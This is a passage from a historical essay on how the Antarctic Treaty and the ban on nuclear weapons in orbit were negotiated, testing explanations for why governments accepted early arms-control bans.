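The two sides met again on 24 January. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States should be ready to claim territory and that the Chiefs opposed international control. Burke added that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviet Union did not. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge of Antarctic policy, replied that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever happened, and that an international arrangement would make it easier to see what they were doing. Mansfield Sprague, a Pentagon official, thought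 the basic issue was which arrangement would leave the United States best placed against the Soviet Union.

They also discussed what a ban should cover. Burke pointed out that a civilian airfield would be easy to convert to military use. General Clyde Eddleman proposed banning only activity for purely military purposes, and Daniels agreed. Daniels had already assured the officers that nobody intended to interfere with the kind of work American forces were doing in Antarctica. The treaty's permission for soldiers and military aircraft to support research therefore protected work the Navy was already doing.

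In March 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower sided with the State Department over the Joint Chiefs, who still wanted to claim territory in Antarctica as soon as possible and give the Soviet Union no say in running the continent. Eisenhower accepted that excluding the Soviets from the talks would not make them leave. His new policy aimed to prevent military use of the continent and keep it open to scientists of all countries.

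### The invitation and the freezing of claims

In May 1958, the United States invited eleven other governments to negotiate. Ten years earlier, it had proposed governing Antarctica jointly with the seven claimants, without the Soviet Union. That plan required the claimants to renounce sovereignty, and all except Britain and New Zealand rejected it immediately.

Antarctica was at least as empty in 1948, when the first attempt at an agreement failed, as in 1958, so emptiness cannot explain why the second attempt succeeded. One difference was the experience of the Geophysical Year. Another was that the United States no longer asked anyone to give up a claim. It had adopted a proposal by Julio Escudero, a Chilean, that governments keep their claims but refrain from enforcing them. This is good evidence for the second explanation, because governments agreed only when the plan left their existing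 stakes alone.

Diplomats from the twelve countries then held 60 confidential meetings over about 16 months. The Soviet Union at first opposed any mention of claims in the treaty. Griffiths reports that it dropped its objection in March 1959, after its deputy foreign minister, Nikolai Firyubin, met Richard Casey, the Australian external affairs minister, in Queensland.

The final wording suited Moscow too. Article IV protects existing claims and any "basis of claim", meaning grounds for a possible future claim, such as past exploration. The Soviet Union and the United States had claimed nothing, so this clause preserved their position.

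Article IV also provides that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. Building a station in a rival's sector therefore does not help a country claim that sector, and the rival can let the station stay without weakening its own claim. This removed one of the main reasons for building bases and made countries less likely to acquire new stakes to defend.

*Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, part of the American delegation's instructions, made the freeze an essential condition of signing. Others included peaceful use, freedom of research and an effective right of inspection. The United States would also refuse to sign unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimants signed. The instructions did not list a ban on nuclear explosions as essential.

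The N.Z. Press Association reported that the preparatory group had drawn up ten principles to guide the conference by the time it opened in Washington on 15 October 1959. Relations between the superpowers were unusually good, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had toured the United States the month before. But Argentina and Chile were wary of weakening their claims and wanted a treaty that would last only ten years. The compromise was a treaty with no expiry date, under which members could call a conference to review it after 30 years.

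### How the treaty came to ban nuclear explosions

The delegations had already agreed to keep nuclear weapons and weapons tests out of Antarctica. Four days into the conference, Argentina surprised them by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion, including those for research or industry, because of the danger of radioactive fallout. Musto describes this in *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions* (Americas Quarterly).

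Argentine officials said that public opinion at home left them no choice. Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, had seemed willing to accept civil explosions, and the Americans suspected that diplomats who sympathised with the opposition were using the issue to hurt his party before an election. The proposal appealed to other countries in the southern hemisphere, and New Zealand added a ban on dumping radioactive waste.

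The United States objected that civil explosions might one day help scientists explore the continent. In early November the delegations debated a compromise from Australia and Argentina, which would have let a country carry out non-military explosions after notifying and consulting the other parties. Phleger reported the positions to Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. The Soviet Union wanted to delete the exception, leaving a total ban. It argued that allowing some explosions would undermine the rule on peaceful use and complicate inspection, but it was also willing to sign a treaty that did not mention the subject. Argentina and New Zealand also preferred a total ban. Argentina could accept the compromise, while New Zealand's second choice was to require unanimous consent for each explosion.

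The pressure for a ban came mainly from small and medium-sized countries without nuclear weapons, several of them close to Antarctica, rather than from the rival superpower.

The issue was the last one the conference settled, and it nearly wrecked the treaty. In the end the United States gave way. According to Musto, it did so because it wanted a propaganda victory, hoped to keep Soviet missiles out of Antarctica, and feared that communist China might otherwise establish itself there without any rules. The third explanation emphasises gains of this kind, and they seem to have done more to change the American position than the absence of a stake did.

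Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, describes the American motive more harshly. He argues that the United States opposed the ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests, and that the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons helped defeat that opposition. He also thinks American policy was more strategic and less enlightened than most accounts suggest. The November record supports Musto on what the delegates were arguing about, since the text before them covered only devices "of a non-military nature". But the two accounts may differ little in practice, because a civil nuclear explosion needs much the same device as a test, and its owner learns much the same things from it.

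The American concession was also provisional. In his statement on the treaty, Eisenhower said it prohibited nuclear explosions "pending general international agreement on the subject", and the superpowers were then discussing a wider test ban in Geneva.

American negotiators defended the option of Antarctic explosions for weeks, but nobody had yet invested in it by building a test site or scheduling an explosion. Argentina would probably have found the negotiators much harder to persuade if an American laboratory had already been operating there.

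### What the signatories kept

In 1959, seven governments had claims in Antarctica, the US Navy had expensive stations there, and the superpowers had possible claims of their own, so "nobody had a stake" is too strong. The treaty accommodated all of these interests, letting the claimants keep their claims and the Navy keep supplying its stations.

This makes the explanation narrower but more convincing. A ban is possible even where interests already exist, though its terms must leave those interests alone, and such terms are much easier to write before any of the interests depend on weapons.

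Even so, the treaty met resistance in Washington. The Senate approved it in August 1960 by 66 votes to 21, after a debate in which opponents said that the Soviet Union would not keep its word and that the United States should have claimed territory. The thaw between the superpowers had ended by then. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and Khrushchev had walked out of a summit in Paris. Good relations may have helped the negotiators finish the treaty, but the Senate approved it without them. If the United States had had a base or weapons programme to lose, the 21 opponents might have found the further votes they needed to block the treaty, since approval requires two-thirds of the senators voting.

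### A precedent for space and the seabed

Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, finds that the United States first justified the treaty as an isolated case. As the strongest nuclear power, it did not want to accept rules in Antarctica that others might ask it to accept elsewhere. Officials were reassured that the continent was too remote for its rules to affect wider disarmament talks. This suggests that Washington signed partly because it thought little was at stake.

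Other governments immediately treated the treaty as a model. The Soviet embassy in Washington called it a good example for other regions, and Howard Beale, the Australian ambassador, suggested applying it to outer space. Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation, came to agree. He told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space, and that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected inspected arms control in Antarctica while demanding it elsewhere.

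The Outer Space Treaty applies its strict, Antarctic-style rule only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which were also uninhabited and free of bases. A narrower rule applies in Earth orbit, where both superpowers already had military satellites. The treaty is therefore stricter roughly where there was no military activity yet, as the second explanation would predict.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 follows a similar pattern. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. Musto reports that the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses, as in Antarctica, but that the United States insisted on the narrower rule, arguing that it would be easier to enforce and would still address the greatest threat. The US Navy also had a stake to protect, because it already used listening equipment on the ocean floor to track Soviet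 submarines. The treaty banned weapons that neither superpower had placed there and did not restrict the listening equipment.

### The objection from the Arctic

A sceptic could reply that governments demilitarised Antarctica because it was remote, frozen and almost useless to an army. In that case, the first explanation covers Antarctica as well as biological weapons, and the timing of the agreement hardly mattered.

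The Arctic seems to support the sceptic. An American newspaper proposed a similar arrangement there as early as 1959, arguing that the superpowers would then find it harder to fire missiles at each other. No such treaty followed. Russia and the United States both have territory in the Arctic, and their nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. The mandate of the Arctic Council, the main forum for the region's governments, excludes military matters. In 2008 the five states on the Arctic Ocean, including Russia and the United States, declared that they saw no need for a comprehensive new legal regime.

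The Arctic differs from Antarctica in both respects. It already had bases and patrols, and it lay on the shortest route between the superpowers. Both explanations would predict its failure to become demilitarised, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

*The Eisenhower Administration and the Origins of Regional Denuclearization* (Musto, 2019) examines proposals from the 1950s to keep nuclear weapons out of Europe, outer space and the developing world as well as Antarctica. The United States opposed them for inhabited regions and was more open to them for uninhabited ones, where it thought it could still prevent the danger. Only the Antarctic proposal succeeded in those years. In 1967, however, Latin American governments, none of which had nuclear weapons, agreed to ban them from their own densely populated region. Their diplomats dismissed the Antarctic Treaty as covering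 an area "of eternal snow". An early ban can therefore work in a place that people care about a great deal.

Musto finds that American officials in the late 1950s pursued the treaty partly because they feared the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. They could not know that this danger would never materialise, and they gave up their own freedom of action to prevent it. They therefore did not share the sceptic's view that Antarctica was irrelevant.

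The fear was real but seems to have been vague. At the two meetings in January 1958, officers and diplomats repeatedly worried about Soviet bases, but nobody described a military operation that either side might launch from them. A state can also fear a rival's base without wanting one of its own. Because Antarctica had little military use, the United States expected to lose much less by staying out than it would gain by keeping Soviet forces out. There were also no existing bases, so the two sides could negotiate without either having to withdraw first.

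### Whether the stakes stay small

If governments agreed because they had little to lose, the treaty might weaken as Antarctica becomes more valuable. Inkstick's *Why Antarctica's Power Struggle Is Coming to Argentina's Southern Tip* describes growing interest in the continent's possible minerals and in sites for commercial and military space equipment. The U.S. Coast Guard Academy (2025) lists new technology and geopolitical rivalry among the trends challenging the treaty.

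Such predictions have a long history. Muntean notes that a State Department report of January 1939 gave aviation, minerals, military strategy and the moves of rival countries as reasons for the United States to consider a claim. People give much the same reasons today, with satellites in place of aircraft. Nobody has yet found minerals in Antarctica that would repay the enormous cost of extracting them.

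The parties acted again before an industry could form. In 1988 they agreed on rules that would have allowed commercial mining, but France and Australia refused to ratify them the following year. In 1991 the parties banned mining. The United States was the last to agree because it wanted the ban to expire on a fixed date. It settled for a clause that changes the procedure for amending the ban after 50 years. This clause led to the mistaken belief that the treaty itself expires in 2048.

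Space equipment is a harder problem because a ground station that receives data from weather satellites may also serve military ones, and the treaty allows the station as long as its purpose is peaceful. A government can therefore acquire a military interest in Antarctica gradually, without building anything that looks like a base. If several governments do so, the ban may be harder to tighten than it was to write in 1959.

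## Third explanation: restraint brought other gains (nuclear weapons in orbit, 1962–1967)

The third explanation is that countries accepted early bans mainly because restraint brought them other gains. The United States, for example, gave up nuclear explosions in Antarctica partly because it wanted a propaganda victory and hoped to keep Soviet missiles off the continent. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is the best case for this explanation. American leaders hoped that giving up bombs on satellites would help win acceptance for spy satellites, make the United States look like the more peaceful space power, and spare it the cost of another arms race. By 1963 the Soviet Union had some of the same interests.

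### How orbital bombardment would have worked

A bomb released from a satellite keeps circling alongside it, because the two are moving at the same speed. To bring the bomb down, a rocket has to slow it until it drops out of orbit. Robert Buchheim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the government, studied the problem for Congress. According to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space policy, Buchheim found that bringing a warhead straight down would take too much propellant to be practical, but that the task became reasonable if the warhead could travel several thousand miles during its descent. Controllers on the ground could start the descent, or a crew in orbit could steer the weapon to its target.

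One satellite would have posed little threat. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it can reach a particular city only some of the time. To threaten every target at any moment, a country would have needed many satellites, each carrying a heavy warhead and a rocket to bring it down.

### The Air Force's case and its critics

In 1958 two American generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, argued that the Pentagon should start research on orbital bombardment immediately. Air Force planners also ran studies, most of them still secret, with titles such as "Earth Satellite Weapon System". Supporters expected that crews could arm the warheads at once and launch them within minutes, and that satellites in varying orbits would be hard to find and attack. They also expected the satellites to need fewer people than bombers or missiles.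 Frank Bristow of the Los Angeles Times thought orbital weapons might make accidental war less likely, because a government whose weapons were safe from surprise attack could take time to check an alarm before retaliating.

The supporters' best argument for putting nuclear weapons in orbit was that the Soviet Union might do it first. In August 1960 Soviet engineers put a 10,000-pound capsule of dogs, rats and mice into orbit and brought it down within seven miles of the intended spot. Putt concluded that the Soviet Union could now deliver a nuclear weapon in the same way. A year later, after the first two Soviet cosmonauts had flown, Khrushchev said his country could replace them with "other loads" and direct these anywhere on Earth.

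Most analysts who studied the idea of putting nuclear weapons in orbit disliked it. A National Security Council report of 1955 said that satellites would always be a poor choice for attacking targets on the ground. In 1958, a public guide to space by Eisenhower's science advisers, quoted in Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, dismissed satellite bombers as "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job". A secret American intelligence estimate of 1962 judged that orbital weapons would remain inferior to intercontinental missiles in accuracy, reaction time, flexibility and vulnerability until the end of the decade. It added that the Soviet Union might still put one into orbit as propaganda.

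Orbital weapons would also have been very expensive. Two Air Force engineers responded to concerns about the cost by saying that the Egyptians had spent a large share of their national income on the pyramids, and that Americans could put the pyramids into orbit for a similar share.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and a leading theorist of arms control, made a better case for keeping the option open. He accepted that nuclear-armed satellites were unlikely to replace bombers, land-based missiles or submarines. But he thought that adding satellites to those forces might make Khrushchev less confident that a surprise attack would succeed. If so, they would strengthen deterrence, and a ban would make war slightly more likely. Schelling thought many people wanted the ban because they had made it a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament. He compared them to a man who has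 given up smoking for his health and refuses to start again after learning that smoking is good for him.

His argument shows that banning a weapon isn't automatically a gain for peace. But it depends on satellites surviving an attack better than the forces the United States already had, and the intelligence estimate listed vulnerability among the satellites' weaknesses. The Navy was also putting missiles on submarines, which were hard to find and could retaliate after a surprise attack. A warhead already in orbit could be used to start a war as well as to answer an attack, so a rival might have found it more alarming than reassuring.

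### The satellites worth protecting

For the United States, photographing the Soviet Union was a much better use of satellites. A RAND report of 1950 had warned that Soviet leaders would see this as a serious violation of their sovereignty. Since they could not at first shoot the satellites down, they would probably protest, attack ground stations or go to war. The report therefore gave as much weight to political preparation as to the technology. Eisenhower's government took this seriously enough to launch a scientific satellite first, although a military one would have been ready sooner.

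The Soviet Union was the first to send a satellite over other countries when it launched Sputnik, and it did not ask their permission. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told Eisenhower that the Soviets "had done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing that satellites could fly freely over any country.

Quarles was also the official who refused LeMay and Putt in 1958, when he told the Air Force that it was out of line and forbade it to include orbital bombardment in its plans. The Pentagon's new research agency, which oversaw military space projects, had meanwhile persuaded the Air Force to stop calling its satellite programme a weapon system. The agency's director hoped this would weaken diplomatic protests against satellites that only observed. American officials were separating spy satellites from weapons four years before anyone negotiated over a ban.

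The Soviet government publicly condemned all spying from above, but Khrushchev was less strict in private. In 1960, after Soviet forces had shot down the U-2, he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that he objected to aircraft flying over his country but not to satellites. Soviet diplomats still kept attacking spy satellites at the United Nations, and Washington couldn't rely on a private remark to de Gaulle.

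### Canada's proposal and Kennedy's question

Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space in 1960, on condition that the United Nations could verify it. President John F. Kennedy repeated the idea in 1961. By then both superpowers supported a ban only as part of "general and complete disarmament", the abolition of almost all weapons, which nobody expected soon. In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister, Harold Green, surprised American negotiators in Geneva by proposing a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space.

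On 26 May Kennedy ordered the State Department to form a committee on space negotiations. The order's instructions, in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memorandums (NSAM)*, begin with "the great national security importance of our satellite reconnaissance programs". He wanted a position that would not restrict the United States or expose its secret programmes, but would still let it work for disarmament.

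The committee advised him to oppose Canada's idea firmly because it did not include inspections. But Porteous (2025) points out in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that defence officials did not want inspections either. Foreign inspectors near American spacecraft might learn about the spy satellites, and even the existence of the agency that ran them, the National Reconnaissance Office, was secret until 1992. Inspectors might miss a small warhead before launch anyway, and the United States could not detect one in orbit. The officials therefore found inspections unacceptable but still thought a ban would be unsafe without them.

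Kennedy found a solution by asking whether the United States had to insist on inspections in every field, and whether the committee had considered a ban that each side would check for itself. Each state would rely on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it could use without entering the other's territory. Negotiators later called these national technical means. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, admitted that his colleagues had not fully examined a declaratory ban. Kennedy told them to do so, writing that such a ban "might be in our interest" if nothing better was possible.

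Porteous presents this as the moment when Kennedy rejected his officials' unanimous advice. In Buono's more cautious version, Kennedy was ready to accept the advice but wanted an answer to his question first, and he did not approve a declaratory ban until October. His question was still a considerable change. American governments had usually insisted on inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept, so the two sides had usually failed to agree.

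An unverified ban was also less risky here than elsewhere. The Soviet Union might still cheat, but it could no longer put bombs into orbit openly and use them for propaganda, and the United States would keep watching its launch sites by satellite.

### The Joint Chiefs' objections and the Soviet refusal

During the summer Kennedy told officials to defend the space programme more forcefully. They were to explain that a military use of space could be peaceful as long as it was not aggressive. On this definition, a CIA spy satellite was peaceful and a satellite carrying a bomb was aggressive. A promise not to build satellites that carried bombs would make it easier to defend spy satellites.

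Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made the promise in a speech in South Bend, Indiana, on 5 September 1962. He said either superpower could put nuclear weapons into orbit, but that this was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. In a passage the National Reconnaissance Office has since released, he added that an American programme would do more than anything else to encourage a Soviet one. He also warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union used space for such weapons.

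Gilpatric's two reasons support different explanations. The United States gave up nothing by refusing to build orbital weapons if they were irrational. But if an American programme would provoke a Soviet one, restraint benefited even a government that thought it could make the weapons work.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less sure that the weapons were useless. They argued that progress might soon make them competitive with missiles based on land and on submarines. They also objected that a ban would hamper American military programmes in space, set a bad precedent by accepting arms control without inspections, and give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon secretly, without fear that the United States would overtake it. The CIA worried that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

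Kennedy read the Joint Chiefs' comments and overruled them. On 2 October he approved the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's plan for a declaratory ban. Kaysen recorded the decision in *Memo to the Secretary of State* and added that Kennedy wanted to be told before anyone put the proposal to the United Nations.

On 17 October Adrian Fisher of the disarmament agency raised the idea with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. They replied that the United States would also have to remove its military bases from Europe and Asia. The Cuban missile crisis had just begun, though the public did not yet know, and the approach went no further. Soviet leaders apparently did not yet want the ban enough to accept it without a very large concession.

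### What changed in Moscow

Less than a year later, the Soviet Union agreed to the ban without getting any bases removed. The main change was in its attitude to spy satellites, since it now had its own and found them useful. Buono adds that Soviet leaders had slowly realised that secrecy could hurt them, because Americans tended to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles when they couldn't count them.

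Relations between the superpowers had also improved since the Cuban crisis. They were about to sign the test ban of 1963, and the Soviet Union had fallen out with China. In July 1963, Cleveland and Meeker told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that both developments improved the prospects for agreements on space law (*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs*). Mexico had already presented a draft treaty in June to ban nuclear weapons in space.

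Inspections were the last obstacle. In September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Garthoff privately that his government had been "very wary" of an American demand for them. Garthoff assured him that the United States would not demand inspections. On 19 September Gromyko told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union was ready to agree to a ban, and Kennedy welcomed the idea the following day.

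Porteous gives Garthoff much of the credit. His assurance helped, but it would probably have achieved little a year earlier, when Gromyko and Dobrynin were still asking about bases, because Soviet interests had not yet changed.

It is also hard to say that the United States won acceptance of its spy satellites by giving up bombs in orbit. Buono calls this acceptance "the biggest prize of all", but by his own account the Soviet Union changed its mind largely because of its own satellites, so it might have stopped protesting without the ban. The ban did give both governments a public distinction between bombs and cameras in orbit, which suited them both.

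### Resolution 1884

On 8 October 1963 Kennedy's senior officials met to decide what kind of agreement they wanted. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* is a useful check on their public speeches because they did not expect outsiders to read it.

The CIA's representative asked whether the Soviet Union would agree not to debate other uses of space. Rusk thought it would. He said the Soviets "appeared to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance activities" and seemed to have begun their own. The representative replied that this had been his agency's only problem. The CIA, one of the most important agencies in the room, could accept the ban because it left spy satellites alone.

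The Joint Chiefs had also changed their position on inspections. A year earlier they had complained that a ban without inspections would set a bad precedent, but now William Foster, the director of the disarmament agency, reported that they opposed accepting inspections in this case. Foster wanted to keep the right to ask for inspections later.

The officers preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because they still wanted to reserve the right to put small nuclear weapons into orbit, possibly to shoot down missiles or satellites. Paul Nitze, speaking for the Pentagon, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why this was necessary. Rusk said everyone would understand the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not say so when asked, it should stay out of the arrangement. General Barksdale Hamlett, representing the Joint Chiefs,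 agreed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that the United States would also accept an explicit reference to nuclear weapons if Moscow preferred one.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, opposed exceptions on practical grounds. He thought the arrangement was safe partly because few objects were in orbit, and that 100 to 500 would be a reason to worry. If governments could lawfully launch many satellites with small defensive nuclear weapons, that safeguard would be lost.

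Kennedy did not want a treaty yet. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, had just spoken to him and reported that a General Assembly resolution would avoid trouble with Congress. Rusk remarked that they were starting at the bottom of the ladder of obligations. Earlier in the meeting, he had worried that too many minor agreements would create an illusion of progress while Berlin, Laos and Vietnam remained unsettled.

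Other countries made it harder for the United States to wait. Richard Gardner of the State Department expected Mexico and Canada to introduce a resolution whatever the United States did. The superpowers therefore preferred to agree on a text themselves and prevent amendments to it.

Mexico submitted the text, and the General Assembly adopted it by acclamation on 17 October 1963 as Resolution 1884. It called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way, and not to help others do so. The United States made a separate statement about its own position instead of adding a withdrawal clause.

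The resolution did not save as much money as its supporters might have hoped. The disarmament agency had warned of a "multiplier effect", in which each new weapon leads the rival to build a counter, which the first side then modifies its weapon to evade. The agency called this a "grim game" and wanted neither superpower to begin it in space, but it admitted that both would still need defensive precautions. In August 1963, two months before the resolution, Kennedy had given top priority to an Air Force anti-satellite weapon as insurance against Soviet bombs in orbit.

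American restraint was also conditional. A 1963 policy paper in the State Department's records recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit as long as the Soviet Union did the same. It favoured "a tacit or negotiated" ban, so an unwritten understanding would have been acceptable.

### From resolution to treaty

The superpowers might have settled for a resolution, which is easier to ignore than a treaty, if they had not been racing to the Moon. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that the world would need a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies within a few years. Less than two months later the Soviet Union landed an unmanned spacecraft on the Moon and received photographs from its surface. An American craft followed that spring. State Department lawyers worried that astronauts might arrive before countries had agreed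 not to claim territory there.

President Lyndon Johnson announced the American proposal on 7 May 1966. He wanted a treaty to prevent claims of sovereignty, protect freedom of research, help astronauts in distress, and ban nuclear weapons, weapons tests and military manoeuvres. Both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. Goldberg later recalled that they agreed on about 80 per cent of the contents, since much of the language came from the Antarctic Treaty and earlier UN resolutions.

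One difference was the treaty's scope. The American draft covered celestial bodies, and the Soviet draft covered space as a whole. The American delegates soon accepted the wider scope because, according to Buono, it did not interfere with any of their plans.

That concession is good evidence for the first explanation, since it required no sacrifice. But the United States had other reasons to want the treaty quickly. Rusk told Goldberg that an early agreement would show the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. It would also keep awkward subjects, such as communications satellites, out of the negotiations.

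### Base visits and tracking stations

The talks began in Geneva on 12 July and stalled after three weeks over two subjects largely unrelated to bombs in orbit.

American negotiators wanted a right to visit any installation on the Moon "at all times". The Soviet draft allowed visits only on a reciprocal basis, and Soviet negotiators said unannounced visitors might endanger a base and its crew. The Americans suspected the Soviet Union would refuse visits by saying it had not asked to inspect anyone else.

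The Soviet Union wanted equal access to tracking stations, the ground facilities that follow satellites and spacecraft. Under its proposal, a country that let the United States build one would have to offer the same to every other party to the treaty. Gromyko feared that America's allies would otherwise shut Soviet engineers out. Rusk replied that he could open American territory but could not force other countries to open theirs. He warned that if the Soviet Union insisted, the superpowers might be the only ones to sign. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, also objected.

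The two sides settled by each giving way on one subject. Visits to bases would be reciprocal and require reasonable advance notice, and countries would continue to negotiate with each other over tracking stations. Soviet negotiators had realised that their own proposal on tracking stations might give the United States a legal claim to build one on Soviet soil.

The superpowers spent weeks arguing about inspections on the Moon, where nobody had built a base, but agreed to have none in orbit, where the ban on nuclear weapons mattered most. As Porteous notes, the treaty's right to visit facilities does not extend to satellites. Inspecting a future Moon base threatened no existing secret. Inspecting satellites would have exposed spy satellite programmes that both governments wanted to protect, so they accepted a weaker check on nuclear weapons in orbit.

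### What poorer countries wanted

Between 1958 and 1967 the membership of the United Nations grew from 82 to 123, mostly because former colonies became independent. These countries had no space programmes, but all of them could vote at the UN, and some had land that the space powers needed for launch sites and tracking stations.

Brazil asked for the most important change. The Soviet draft said in its preamble that states should explore space for the benefit of all peoples, whatever their level of development. Brazil had this moved to Article I, among the treaty's binding provisions. Gallagher and Steinbruner argue that the United States had to accept the change to get wide support for free use of space, the principle that allowed its satellites to fly over other countries. On this view, poorer countries were also part of the bargain over reconnaissance, accepting satellites overhead in return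 for a promise that space would be explored for their benefit too.

The promise was vague. J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, worried that poorer countries might expect free use of American communications satellites. Egypt had asked for an explicit duty to provide facilities to countries without space programmes, but did not get one.

Poorer countries had even less success in tightening the military rules. India's delegation called the ban's failure to cover conventional weapons disastrous, and Mongolia agreed. President William Tubman of Liberia called for a moratorium of up to ten years on all space exploration because he thought human knowledge was growing faster than human understanding. The superpowers accepted general language about sharing benefits more readily than limits on weapons they might want.

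According to another State Department note, Goldberg was still reporting unsettled legal questions at the end of November 1966, including how to define outer space. The treaty left the term undefined, and the General Assembly approved it unanimously on 19 December.

### The Senate votes 88–0

The treaty still needed the Senate's approval, and at the hearings in March and April 1967 senators asked mainly about security. They wanted to know whether the treaty would give Soviet inspectors access to American spy satellites or forbid observation from space, and the answer to both was no.

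General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs who would later defend biological weapons to Nixon, supported the treaty. He told the senators that it would not reduce American military activity in space and would probably increase it, since the United States would need more reconnaissance to watch for cheating and more research on anti-satellite weapons. He also argued that world opinion would restrain a government considering breaking the treaty. Senator Strom Thurmond thought the Soviet Union would ignore it. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, answered that the few bombs the Soviet Union could hide in orbit would not be a serious threat.

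Senator Eugene McCarthy said he would rather have countries fight in space than where people lived. But on 25 April the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none. Buono thinks no senator wanted to be the one who voted against peace in space.

The vote is weak evidence that the senators considered the ban important. The country's most senior military officer had told them that the armed forces would lose very little, and approving the treaty brought obvious political credit. Johnson also wanted the treaty to project a peaceful image. When it entered into force in October, he claimed in *Remarks at Ceremony Marking the Entry Into Force* (Johnson, 1967) that it prohibited weapons tests in space, but it prohibited them only on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

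### How much did the superpowers give up?

Historians still disagree about whether the treaty restrained anyone. Walter McDougall, writing in the 1980s, gave it some credit for making space accessible to developing countries but considered it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. He mocked diplomats for celebrating as if they had prevented astronauts with ray guns from fighting a colonial war on the Moon. The political scientist Everett Dolman calls the treaty "a slick diplomatic maneuver" that gained time for the United States and checked Soviet expansion.

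McDougall's criticism supports the first explanation, because he thinks the superpowers banned things they had little reason to do. Dolman's is closer to the third, because the manoeuvre he describes gave the United States something it wanted by gaining time and holding back a rival.

Buono agrees that the treaty left conventional weapons alone, that leaders wanted good publicity, and that spy satellites mattered a great deal. But he also thinks people valued space as a place of peace. Writers in the 1930s had imagined it as a chance for a fresh start, and lawyers in the 1950s wanted to keep conquest and colonialism out of it. One of them, Andrew Haley, drafted rules to protect any life on other planets from human beings. Buono argues that by the time governments negotiated, putting bombs in orbit would have betrayed a widely shared hope, so leaders had good reason not to do it.

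The minutes of October 1963 give this argument little direct support. They record no official saying that space should remain peaceful for its own sake. The officials talked about Congress, Soviet intentions, reconnaissance and how to leave the arrangement. The timing also fits Buono's argument poorly, because the ideal was already popular in 1957 but agreement came only after Soviet interests had changed.

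But the ideal of peace in space could have indirectly influenced leaders who thought mainly about their own country's advantage. Kennedy and Johnson could gain a peaceful reputation by banning bombs in orbit only because many people cared about that ideal. Canada, Mexico and other countries without such weapons also kept raising the subject when the superpowers would have put it off.

The weapon's low value explains why the United States did not build bomb satellites, but not why it negotiated a treaty, since a government can decline to build a poor weapon without one. The other gains explain why Kennedy and Johnson went further and made a promise. But there is little sign that those gains would have persuaded either superpower to give up something it valued. Both kept their ballistic missiles, their military satellites and the option of conventional weapons in space. The ban on nuclear tests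 in space is a partial exception, since the American test Starfish Prime had shown that such explosions could disable satellites, though it had disabled American ones too.

Soviet records of the decisions in 1963 and 1966 would help settle the dispute. If Soviet leaders discussed protecting their satellites or avoiding a costly race with a richer rival, that would strengthen the third explanation. If they said only that the weapon was poor, that would strengthen the first. To support Buono, a historian would need private papers showing that leaders on either side turned down a useful weapon because it would spoil space as a place of peace.

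A change in technology would have been an even better test. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs predicted that orbital weapons might become as good as land-based missiles. If they had, and both superpowers had still kept the ban, it would be hard to argue that the superpowers had given up nothing. The nearest case is the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a Soviet missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a full circuit. It supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union tested it both before and after signing the treaty.

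## Were the dangers foreseen or already felt?

Governments signed the three treaties before anyone had bombed a city from orbit, based missiles in Antarctica or fought a germ war between great powers, but after related things had gone wrong. An American nuclear test had crippled satellites, nerve gas had twice escaped the US Army's control, Japan had spread plague in China, and Argentine troops had fired over a British landing party. If these events moved governments to act, the treaties owe less to foresight than they appear to, and are weaker evidence that states will act on a warning alone.

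### Starfish Prime

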